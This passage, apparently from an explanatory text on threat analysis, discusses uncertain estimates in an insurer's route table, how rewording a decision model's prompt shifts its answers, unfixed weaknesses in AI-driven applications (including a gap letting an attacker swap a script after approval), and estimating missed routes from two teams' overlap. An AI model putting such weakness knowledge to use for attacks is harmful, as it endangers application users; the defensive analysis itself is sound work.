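A threat analysis of a whole system takes time from people who know the software, the business and the attackers, and much of the result depends on their judgement. In the insurer's table of routes, only the 6% figure comes from a test. If corrupt garages were behind 30 claims a year instead of 100, that route would cost 21,600 euros, and forged claims would become the most expensive route. The insurer should vary each guess this way and spend its research budget on those that could change a decision.

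The analysis also goes out of date. Li and colleagues note that rewording the question given to a decision model can change the meaning of its answer, even if the program that uses the answer stays the same. A review that covers only changes to the program would miss this.

Finding an attack route also doesn't mean that developers will close it. They began work on 1,089 of the 1,359 weaknesses that Li and colleagues collected, but 198 of the ones they worked on remained exploitable even in correctly configured applications. Together with the 270 that nobody tried to fix, just over a third had no effective solution. Some developers knowingly accepted the danger. One left a gap that let an attacker replace a script after its approval, because the alternative was to make a person approve every script, which would have stopped the automated work.

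Missed routes are harder to deal with because nobody knows how many there are. McGraw and colleagues warn that their own security principles are incomplete and sometimes conflict. The insurer can roughly estimate the number of missed routes by asking two teams to analyse the application separately. Suppose one team finds 12 routes and the other finds ten, and only six of the 16 different routes are on both lists. The result then depends a great deal on who does the analysis.

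The overlap also helps estimate how many routes both teams missed. The first team found six of the second team's ten routes, or 60%. If the teams' discoveries were independent and all routes were equally easy to find, the first team's 12 routes would be about 60% of the total. The total would then be about 20, including four that neither team found. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.
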